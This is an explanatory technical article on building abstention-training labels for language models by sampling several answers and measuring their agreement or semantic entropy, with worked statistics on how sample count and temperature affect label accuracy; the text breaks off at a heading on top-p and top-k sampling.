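# Choosing the sample count, temperature and prompt when labeling questions for abstention training

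## How sampled answers become "I don't know" training labels

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software draws each token at random from probabilities the model computes, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. In abstention training, a trainer pairs the questions on which a model's repeated answers disagree with the reply "I don't know", and pairs the remaining questions with an ordinary answer. The trainer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on these pairs, in the hope that it will decline similar questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

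*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, including refusals of harmful or unanswerable requests. The labels described here cover only questions that have an answer, which the model may or may not be able to give. These questions can be labeled by checking the model's answers against an answer key, but keys cost money, and many questions don't have one. Labeling by agreement among the model's own answers is appealing mainly because it needs no key.

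### One question, ten answers

Suppose a trainer asks a small model "What is the capital of Australia?" The trainer first samples one answer at a low temperature, called the standard response, and saves it as a possible training target. Temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the model's next-token probabilities. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at T = 1 it samples from its unchanged probabilities. The trainer then samples N more answers at a higher temperature, where N is the sample count, in this case ten.

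Suppose seven of the ten answers name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The wordings vary ("Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Canberra"), so a second program groups answers with the same meaning into clusters. The agreement share is the fraction of answers in the largest cluster, here 0.7. The semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters. It is zero when all ten agree and 0.80 for clusters of 7, 2 and 1.

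The trainer compares that second number with a cut-off, τ. If the number is above τ, the trainer labels the question "abstain" and sets its training target to "I don't know". Otherwise, the label is "answer" and the target is the standard response. This question trains the model to decline if τ is 0.75, and to answer, most likely with "Canberra", if τ is 1.0. The procedure does not include checking whether "Canberra" is correct.

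### Semantic entropy and its plug-in estimate

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the measure. The probability of a meaning C, given a question q, is the sum of the probabilities of all the word sequences s that express it:

P(C | q) = Σ P(s | q), summed over every s in C

Semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of that distribution over meanings:

SE(q) = −Σ P(C | q) ln P(C | q), summed over every meaning C

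Their example shows the effect of the first sum. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over word strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33 because the two Paris answers have the same meaning and a combined probability of 0.9.

Nobody can list every sentence a model might produce, so in practice the trainer has to estimate. The plug-in estimate treats the observed cluster frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. With n of the N answers in a given cluster:

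SE(q) ≈ −Σ (n/N) ln(n/N), summed over the observed clusters

For the Australian example, this gives 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats. Nats are the unit used with natural logarithms.

Kuhn and colleagues weighted the answers by the model's sequence probabilities, which commercial providers often hide. For those cases, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed counting the answers with each meaning instead, and found that this detects wrong answers about as well. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, showed that the count-based estimate tends to be too low at ten samples because a small batch misses some of the rarer meanings.

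With N fixed at ten, the estimate can take only a limited set of values. Some of them, worked out from the formula:

| Split of ten answers | Agreement share | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| ten different meanings | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Entropy and agreement share do not always rank questions the same way. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the 7, 2, 1 split, so an entropy cut-off of 0.75 would label the coin-toss question "answer" and the Canberra question "abstain". A trainer who mainly wants to know whether one answer dominates might reasonably prefer the agreement share.

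Entropy cut-offs also depend on the base of the logarithm. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applies the same count formula with base-10 logarithms, so fifteen answers can score at most 1.18, compared with 2.71 with natural logarithms. Anyone who reuses a cut-off from another paper needs to know both its logarithm base and its N.

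### Deciding that two answers match

Two answers belong in the same cluster when each entails, or implies, the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Canberra" on its own is not a claim. The entailment model can be a small specialised network such as DeBERTa or a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none match.

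Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 generated answers they had labeled by hand. It was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95.5% on CoQA (questions about short passages). That is good, but one misjudged answer in an otherwise unanimous batch of ten raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33.

Some mistakes come from the entailment test itself. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the date 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate clusters and the question looked uncertain. Labeling it "I don't know" on that basis would teach over-refusal, which is abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly.

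### The recipe of Tjandra and colleagues, and R-Tuning-U

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used this measurement to create training data for Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They drew 2,500 random questions from each of four datasets and kept 2,000 for training and 500 for validation. The datasets were TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine), NQ (real search queries) and SQuAD (reading comprehension, here without the passages). For each question, they generated a standard response at T = 0.1 and ten sampled answers at T = 1.0, clustered the ten by two-way entailment, and computed the plug-in estimate. Questions with an estimate above τ got the target "I don't know the answer." and the others kept the standard response.

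They ran the procedure with two prompts, one asking for a complete sentence and the other giving five worked examples and asking for the briefest possible answer. They also used two entailment models, DeBERTa and the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so one batch of answers could yield two sets of labels. They tested nine evenly spaced cut-offs (τ) from 0.25 to 2.25, nearly the full range of possible scores for ten samples. The smallest score above zero is 0.33, so τ = 0.25 labels a question "abstain" if any of its answers differ in meaning. At τ = 2.25, all ten answers must differ in meaning, because a single matching pair lowers the score to 2.16. Making the labels required no answer key, but choosing among the cut-offs did. On the paper's combined measure of accuracy and willingness to answer, the resulting models mostly matched or beat those from earlier methods. *KA2L* (2026) also makes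 labels by clustering sampled answers with two-way entailment and applying a threshold to their semantic entropy.

R-Tuning-U, an earlier method from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), skips the clustering. It samples ten answers per question at T = 0.7, computes the entropy from how often each distinct answer appears, ranks the training questions by entropy, and marks the most uncertain half. Counting distinct strings works for multiple-choice letters and one-word facts, but it inflates the entropy of whole-sentence answers because different wordings of the same answer are counted separately. Suppose the seven Canberra answers above came in three wordings, used four times, twice and once, and the two Sydney answers came in two wordings. The string counts would be 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, giving an entropy of 1.61 nats, double the 0.80 nats from grouping the answers by meaning.

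The 50% rule labels half the questions uncertain however strong the model is, and a question's label depends on which other questions are in the set. If the model's sampled answers agree perfectly on more than half the questions, those questions tie at zero uncertainty and have to be split arbitrarily. A fixed cut-off sets no quota, but the proportion of "abstain" labels can then vary widely between models and datasets.

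R-Tuning-U also differs in its training targets. Zhang and colleagues kept the correct reference answer in every training example and appended "I am unsure" for the uncertain half, so the method needs reference answers to write the targets, though not to sort the questions. Tjandra and colleagues use the name R-Tuning-U for a different baseline, which reuses their own samples at T = 1.0 and the same nine cut-offs, with the abstention phrase as the target. Their comparison therefore tests counting answers by string against counting them by meaning, and does not test the 50% rule.

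### Why the settings matter

A label made this way describes the model only as sampled with one N, one T and one prompt, and the published recipes differ on all three. A third recipe, *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), takes six answers at T = 0.2 and puts a different worked example in front of the question each time. If a lower temperature turned the 7, 2, 1 split into 9, 1, the entropy would fall to 0.33 and the Canberra question would change from "abstain" to "answer" at τ = 0.75, with no change to the model. Such a label flip can also happen when sampling is repeated under identical settings, since a second batch might split 8, 1, 1 (entropy 0.64, below the cut-off) or 6, 3, 1 (0.90, above it).

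How much such flips matter is hard to establish, because most published tests of these settings don't train a model. They measure how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers, usually by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). A setting that improves detection plausibly improves the labels, and better labels plausibly improve the trained model, but each of these steps needs its own evidence.

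### Stable answers and correct answers

Agreement measures how stable an answer is when the trainer asks again, but the trainer wants to know whether the answer is correct. Stability and correctness often go together. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question from OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and counted an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy computed on the wording. Both results concern detecting wrong answers in models that had not been retrained to abstain.

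The labels go wrong in both directions when stability doesn't match correctness. The model that names Canberra seven times in ten may be trained to decline. The result is worse for a model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten. Its answers form one cluster with zero entropy, so the label is "answer" and the standard response, "Sydney", becomes the training target. Taking more samples doesn't fix this, because as N grows the plug-in estimate converges on the entropy of the model's own distribution over meanings, which doesn't measure correctness and is zero or very near it for this model.

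Farquhar and colleagues are explicit about the limit. They built the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes gives KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D. Consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data, fall outside the method's reach. (The vocabulary is unsettled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" almost the other way round, for errors that recur however one phrases the question.)

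Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common consistent errors are. Whenever a model's most probable answer was wrong, they drew fifteen more at T = 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the first. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so the share of errors that agreement cannot catch rises with model size. Semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. The low scores follow almost from the definition, since that test set contains only errors on which the samples agree, so the counts are more informative. Another model can sometimes help where more samples cannot. Llama-3.1-70B made the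 same consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong.

With an answer key, the trainer can distinguish questions the model consistently gets right from those it consistently gets wrong. Dong and colleagues group questions by whether any of six sampled answers matches the reference and whether the semantic entropy is zero. A question that the model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times is grouped as never correct with zero entropy, whereas labeling by agreement alone would put it with the questions the model always gets right. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) doesn't use agreement. It samples several answers, has a language model judge each one against the reference, and uses the average as a knowledge score. Both approaches require reference answers, an expense that agreement labels were supposed to avoid.

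The number of wrong answers that become training targets without an answer key depends on the model, the questions and the cut-off, but it can be large. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) fine-tuned six small models to abstain, using the probability each model gave to its own answer instead of repeated sampling. Like repeated sampling, this signal misses some confident wrong answers. Wrong answers with confidence too high to flag made up 36% of all items, and for questions like these the method keeps the model's wrong answer as the training target.

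## How many answers to sample per question

The sample count N controls only how closely a question's label matches the one the trainer would assign after unlimited sampling. A small batch can miss that label through random error, which varies from batch to batch, or through bias, which pushes batches in the same direction on average. Repeating the sampling reveals only the random error. More samples cannot repair the label of a question that the model consistently gets wrong.

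### Random error and label flips

Take a model whose true probability of answering "Canberra" is p = 0.7. Each sampled answer either falls in that cluster or doesn't, and the draws are independent, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The typical distance between the observed agreement share and the true one is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/N):

| Sample count N | Standard error at p = 0.7 | Share within one standard error |
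|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many answers. It is largest for evenly split questions and small for nearly unanimous ones. At p = 0.95, ten answers give a standard error of 0.07.

Suppose the trainer labels a question "answer" when at least six of its ten sampled answers agree. This question's true share of 0.7 is above that cut-off, so it should be labeled "answer". But under the binomial distribution, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer of the ten samples say "Canberra", which would put the question in the training set as "I don't know". Two independent batches of ten would give this question different labels about 26% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85).

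The next table keeps the same rule, 60% agreement or more, and shows how often a question that deserves "answer" gets "abstain" instead.

| N | Agreeing answers needed | True share 0.65 | True share 0.7 | True share 0.8 | True share 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 24% | 16% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 6 | 25% | 15% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 12 | 24% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 30 | 19% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
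| 100 | 60 | 13% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A question's distance from the cut-off affects label accuracy more than N does. At a true share of 0.9, even five answers nearly always produce the right label. At 0.65, going from five answers to twenty doesn't make the label more accurate, partly because small batches often land exactly on 60%, which the rule counts as enough, and this makes them look more accurate. Getting the error down to 5% takes about 50 answers at a true share of 0.7 and more than 200 at 0.65. The number of flipped labels in a whole dataset therefore depends mostly on how many of its questions lie close to the cut-off.

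A trainer who wants stable labels could leave doubtful cases unlabeled. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), a study of whether language models hold consistent political positions, uses a similar rule. The researchers sample 30 responses to each statement, then resample those responses 1,000 times (bootstrapping) to put a 95% interval around the share that agree with the statement. They treat the model's position as reliable only if the interval excludes both 0.45 and 0.55. By the usual normal approximation, about 22 of the 30 responses must match each other to meet this standard.

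Ten answers would rarely pass such a test. If the cut-off is 0.6 and the trainer requires a 95% interval that lies entirely on one side of it, a question can be labeled "answer" only if all ten answers match, and "abstain" only if two or fewer do. Three to nine matches leave the question undecided.

Semantic entropy has the same problem. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of ln p across draws, divided by √N. If the true probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the standard error is 0.22 nats at N = 10 and 0.07 at N = 100. This question's true entropy is 0.80, so a cut-off of 0.75 is within one standard error of it even at N = 100.

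### Why small batches make a model look surer

Bias is easiest to see with two samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. Two sampled answers agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving an estimate of 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. Averaging a thousand such pairs would give a precise estimate near 0.35, which is still half the correct value.

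Statisticians have known the first-order size of this shortfall since the 1950s. For K possible meanings and N samples, the plug-in estimate falls below the true entropy on average by about

(K − 1) / (2N)

With K = 5 meanings and N = 10 samples, the formula gives a bias of 0.2 nats, and an exact calculation for five equally likely meanings gives 0.23. At N = 100 the formula gives 0.02. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the standard error, but at N = 10 it can still be large enough to change labels.

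The Canberra question, for example, has true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.80, so at a cut-off of 0.75 it should be labeled "abstain". But the plug-in score from ten answers averages only 0.69, below the cut-off. Ten answers would score above 0.75 only 47% of the time, so the trainer would mislabel the question slightly more often than not.

The agreement share is also biased, because the trainer uses whichever cluster happens to be largest, and the largest of several noisy counts tends to be too high. The binomial calculation above is for one particular answer and works when a single answer dominates. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the largest cluster contains on average 69% of five answers, 62% of ten and 54% of a hundred. The six-of-ten rule would label such a question "answer" 75% of the time, since the question fails only on an exact 5–5 split.

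Both biases make the model look more certain than it is, so the trainer labels too many questions "answer" and trains on more of the model's unstable answers.

Clustering mistakes can instead raise the score, by putting answers with the same meaning in separate clusters. McCabe and colleagues compared their clustering with a human's on 100 GPT-4o-mini responses to each question in a small test set. The entailment model they went on to use agreed with the human on 85% of answer pairs where the human saw several meanings, and on 89% where the human saw only one. So the total error could go in either direction on any given dataset, and more samples won't remove the part that comes from clustering.

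The sample count also affects how strict a cut-off is. With a cut-off of 0.25 nats, a question passes at N = 10 only if all ten answers agree, but at N = 20 it can pass with one dissenting answer, because the entropy is then 0.20 nats. Moving from ten samples to twenty without changing the cut-off therefore relaxes the rule.

### Correcting for meanings the batch missed

McCabe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured the shortfall on five instruction-tuned models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, sampling answers at T = 1.0. They used four datasets, HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and POTATO. They built POTATO from 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth".

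The true semantic entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so the paper uses an estimate from 100 samples as a stand-in, weighting the answers by the model's own probabilities. It supports this choice by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each further group of ten adds little information. The stand-in still comes from a plug-in formula, so it is probably a little low, and the real shortfall at ten samples is probably somewhat larger than reported.

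Their corrections start from an idea in ecology. An ecologist who catches ten insects and finds several species represented by a single specimen should suspect that many species remain uncaught. The same goes for meanings. Let f₁ be the number of meanings that appear exactly once among the N answers. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

Ĉ = 1 − f₁/N

For the 7, 2, 1 split, f₁ is 1 and the coverage is 0.9.

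The Chao–Shen estimator uses this coverage to adjust the entropy. With p̂ for the observed share of each meaning:

H = −Σ Ĉp̂ ln(Ĉp̂) / (1 − (1 − Ĉp̂)^N), summed over the observed meanings

Multiplying each share by Ĉ reserves some probability for meanings the batch missed. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that adjusted share appears at least once in N draws. Dividing by it gives more weight to the rare meanings in the batch, to make up for similar ones that weren't sampled.

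The "hybrid" estimator that McCabe and colleagues propose keeps the Chao–Shen formula but replaces Ĉ with k/S, where k is the number of observed meanings and S is an estimate of how many exist. They take S as the larger of two quantities:

- the Good–Turing count, kN/(N − f₁);
- a graph-based count, U = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ), which Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed in 2024. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian (a matrix that describes how a network hangs together) of a graph linking every pair of answers by their entailment probability.

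If all N answers differ, the Good–Turing count would divide by zero, so they use U alone.

The mean squared errors for Llama-3.1-8B, with ten samples judged against the 100-sample reference, show a consistent order:

| Dataset | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

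The hybrid had the lowest error in all twenty pairings of model and dataset, but it is still a rough estimate. The typical error on BioASQ, after taking square roots, falls from about 1.3 to 0.9. For comparison, the plug-in score from ten answers is at most 2.30 if the logarithms are natural.

Much of the BioASQ error probably doesn't affect the labels. A question with an estimated entropy of 3.5 from 100 samples and 2.2 from ten gets "abstain" either way under nearly any cut-off. The errors that change labels are smaller ones close to the cut-off, which mean squared error gives little weight.

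McCabe and colleagues mistakenly describe coverage as the fraction of all possible meanings that the batch contains, k/S. Good–Turing estimates the total probability of those meanings instead. If a model gives one answer 91% of the time and nine others 1% of the time each, a batch containing only the common answer has covered a tenth of the meanings but 91% of the probability. The two fractions are equal only when all meanings are equally likely. The Chao–Shen entropy correction needs the probability version, so the mistake doesn't affect it, but the paper's estimate of how many meanings exist will tend to be too low when some are rare.

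Applying Chao–Shen to individual ten-answer splits shows what the correction would do to labels:

| Split of ten answers | Good–Turing coverage | Plug-in entropy | Chao–Shen entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 8, 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.43 |

A unanimous batch still has an estimated entropy of zero, so the correction doesn't help when the sample missed all of a question's rarer answers. Answers that occur once now add much more to the estimate, which moves the 8, 1, 1 split from below a cut-off of 0.75 to above it. That is right if the single answers reflect real uncertainty. If one of them is a correct answer that the entailment model put in the wrong cluster, the correction makes the error larger. Anyone who switches estimators has to choose the cut-off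 again.

### SENECA

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) addresses a weakness of Good–Turing coverage, which depends entirely on the meanings that appear once. When ten answers split 8 and 2 between two meanings, no meaning appears once, so Good–Turing coverage is 100%, as if the batch had missed nothing.

They estimate the missing probability m by requiring it to be consistent with itself. Suppose the observed shares shrink by a factor of 1 − m, and the missing m spreads evenly over ν unseen meanings. One can then calculate how much probability a batch of N would miss on average, and solve for the m that reproduces itself:

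m = (1 − m) Σ p̂(1 − (1 − m)p̂)^N + m(1 − m/ν)^N

The first term covers the observed meanings and the second covers the unseen ones. ν comes from a separate estimate of how many meanings exist and is at least one. With one unseen meaning, the 7, 2, 1 split gives m ≈ 0.095, close to Good–Turing's 0.1, while the 8, 2 split gives about 0.05, where Good–Turing gives zero. The Chao–Shen formula, with 1 − m in place of Ĉ, then gives the entropy.

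McCabe and Huang tested the method on 72 simulated distributions, running 1,000 trials on each and drawing ten items per trial. The true entropy is known exactly in a simulation, so this test doesn't need the 100-sample stand-in. With 20 to 50 possible categories, the root mean squared error was 0.81 to 1.39 for the plug-in estimate, 0.57 to 0.74 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 to 0.60 for SENECA. With two to ten categories, the gap was much narrower, at 0.33 to 0.37 for the plug-in estimate and 0.25 to 0.33 for SENECA. Short factual questions are usually more like the second case. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of fewer than four distinct meanings per ten answers, even when the model was wrong.

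In the simulations, the estimators with the least bias on many-category distributions, such as Chao–Shen, generally varied most from batch to batch, while the plug-in estimate had the most bias and varied least. SENECA fell between the two. A less biased estimator may therefore give a trainer fewer labels that are wrong in the same direction but more labels that change on a second run.

On real language models the benefit nearly disappears. McCabe and Huang tested how well each method detects wrong answers, using five models and six question sets. SENECA and four other corrected estimators all beat the plug-in score on average AUROC, but they differed from one another by at most about 0.00055. They note that detection only requires ranking answers, so it doesn't strictly test whether an entropy estimate is accurate. Neither paper retrained a model, so whether a corrected estimate improves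 abstention training is an open question.

### Where ten came from

The habit of using ten samples goes back at least to 2023, when Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question in the experiments that introduced semantic entropy. Based on a plot of AUROC against the number of samples, they wrote that fewer than twenty are often enough for good uncertainty estimates. They were partly trying to show that the method needs far fewer samples than earlier work had assumed, and they also wanted to limit computation. They called their entropy estimator unbiased, but McCabe and colleagues found that the version weighted by sequence probabilities underestimates entropy by about as much as the version based on plain counts, and McCabe and Huang note that no unbiased estimator of this kind exists in general.

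Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question in their question-answering tests, citing an analysis in their supplement. To check claims in biographies, they used only three new answers plus the original claim. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, write that Farquhar and colleagues considered only N = 10, which fits the main results but not the supplement.

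Ten samples per question was the most common choice when McCabe and colleagues surveyed the field's settings, though Lin, Trivedi and Sun had used twenty. Tjandra and colleagues kept ten for abstention training, and Zhang and colleagues had also used ten for R-Tuning-U, with a different measure. Because the original tests measured detection, the convention reflects how many samples are enough to rank answers by risk, with an amount of computation researchers could manage.

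### Detection quality against sample count

Ciosek and colleagues tested that convention in the most detail. For each combination of three open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B) and four datasets, they generated 100 answers at T = 1.0 to each of 1,000 questions. They then drew smaller batches from those answers, recomputed the entropy and measured how well it detected wrong low-temperature answers on 800 held-out questions. They also fixed two bugs in the code of Farquhar and colleagues, one of which occasionally put two identical answers in different clusters.

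The AUROC of the plug-in estimate for the two Llama models rose as follows:

| N | Llama-2, TriviaQA | Llama-3.2, TriviaQA | Llama-2, NQ | Llama-3.2, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.699 | 0.652 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.706 | 0.738 | 0.707 | 0.697 |
| 5 | 0.734 | 0.775 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 7 | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.750 |

A single answer always scores zero, so N = 1 performs no better than chance. Across these two models and all four datasets, the average rises from 0.68 at two samples to 0.77 at five, but only 0.78 at seven. The paper's Bayesian estimator, which can also choose N for each question, does better than the plug-in estimate mainly at the smallest sample counts.

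A narrower test also found little gain from extra samples. Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, asked GPT-4 to rate the truth of short political statements from 0 to 100, and took the share of samples giving the most common rating as its confidence. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, fell only from 0.246 at two samples to 0.232 at five and 0.226 at ten. This result may not carry over to factual questions, because samples are less likely to agree exactly on a 101-point scale, where 80 and 85 count as different answers.

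Very small batches also give coarse scores. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement with three extra samples was the weakest confidence signal for both models tested, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, and it often gave many questions identical scores. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of the nine errors examined for a DeepSeek model and two of the eight for Claude Sonnet. These counts are small, and some of these errors would presumably have stayed unanimous at any N.

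*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) uses five sampled answers per question to make a decision much like abstention labeling. If the semantic entropy of a small model's answers exceeds a cut-off, the system sends the question to a larger model. In one example, the answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives an entropy of 1.922 bits against a cut-off of 1.343. Five answers can split in only seven ways, and the possible scores nearest the cut-off are 0.971 for a 3-2 split and 1.371 for a 3-1-1 split. Changing one answer can therefore reverse the decision. Mudgal did not test other sample counts.

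### Why a flat AUROC curve doesn't mean stable labels

A label depends on which side of a fixed threshold a question falls. AUROC reflects only how the answers rank across the whole dataset, so the table from Ciosek and colleagues doesn't prove that five to ten answers are enough for labeling.

A made-up dataset of 100 questions shows how far the two can separate. The score for each question is the share of samples that match the standard response:

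- 40 questions have a true share of 0.95, and the model gets all of them right.
- 40 have a true share of 0.65, and the model gets half of them right.
- 20 have a true share of 0.30, and the model gets all of them wrong.

With unlimited samples, the AUROC would reach its maximum of 0.917, which is below 1 because the right and wrong answers in the middle group have identical true shares. Ten samples already give 0.895, so a plot of AUROC against N would look almost flat from there on. Yet with a cut-off of 0.6, a batch of ten samples puts about 11 of the 100 questions on the wrong side. Ten of those come from the middle group, where the model's answers are right half the time. Noise that reorders the questions in that group barely lowers the AUROC, because the ones the model gets right have no higher true share than the ones it gets wrong.

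Averaging also hides the instability. When Ciosek and colleagues redrew their batches, the AUROC at five samples typically moved by only about 0.01. A change this small is expected from a figure that summarizes 800 questions, and many individual scores could still have changed from one draw to the next.

A bias that shifts every question's score equally does not change AUROC. Subtracting 0.2 nats from every score preserves the ranking, but it changes every question that was less than 0.2 nats above the cut-off from "abstain" to "answer". In practice, the underestimate varies with the number of possible meanings, so it changes the ranking somewhat, but the part common to all questions still has no effect on AUROC.

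It is unclear whether these flips harm the trained model. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples may average out some random label noise, but not a consistent bias toward "answer". Testing this directly requires training runs that vary the sample count, and a published sweep of that kind used reinforcement learning. Until someone repeats it for fine-tuning, a trainer who chooses N = 10 because detection curves flatten there is relying on a result about ranking, and labels near the cut-off are likely to be unreliable.

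## Which temperature to sample at

More samples bring an entropy estimate closer to the entropy of the model's answers at the temperature used for sampling. They don't correct for the choice of temperature, because the model has a different distribution over answers at each one.

For every possible next token, the model computes a raw score, the logit. The sampling software divides each logit by T before turning the scores into probabilities. With x_k as the logit of token k:

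p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T), summed over every token i

This has the same effect as raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model answers the Canberra question with a single token and, at T = 1, gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and dividing by 0.54 gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The same calculation at other temperatures:

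| T | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.5% |

With a cut-off of 0.5 nats, this question gets the label "abstain" at T = 1 and "answer" at T = 0.5, although the model is the same.

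Lowering the temperature reduces entropy for some questions but hardly changes it for others, so the trainer can't compensate just by lowering the cut-off. For example, a model that is evenly split between two answers stays evenly split at any temperature, so its entropy is always 0.69. That is lower than the Canberra question's entropy at T = 1 but about twice as high at T = 0.5, with the order reversing at roughly T = 0.8.

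Lowering the temperature largely preserves the entropy that comes from a few similarly likely answers, but removes most of the entropy that comes from many rare ones. For example, if the model gives one answer 80% of the time and twenty others 1% each, the entropy is 1.10 at T = 1 and only 0.03 at T = 0.5. A trainer might prefer to discount rare answers, but this is a different definition of uncertainty, and no choice of entropy cut-off makes the two definitions equivalent.

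### Answers longer than one token

The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it (Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). The software applies temperature to each token separately and rescales the probabilities at every step, which is different from raising the probability of the whole answer to the power 1/T.

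Suppose someone asks a model who designed a building. With probability 0.6 the answer starts with "John", followed by one of ten equally likely surnames. With probability 0.4 it starts with "Zaha", always followed by "Hadid".

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5, token by token | T = 0.5, if it acted on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zaha Hadid" | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Each of the ten Johns | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
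| Entropy (nats) | 2.05 | 2.21 | 0.90 |

Cooling has made the most probable full answer less likely and raised the entropy, because it increased the probability of "John" relative to "Zaha" but left the surnames tied. Exact ties are rare in practice, and cooling usually lowers the entropy. How much depends on where in the sentence the model is uncertain, so the table for one-token answers is only a rough guide to whole-sentence answers.

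### Top-p and top-k

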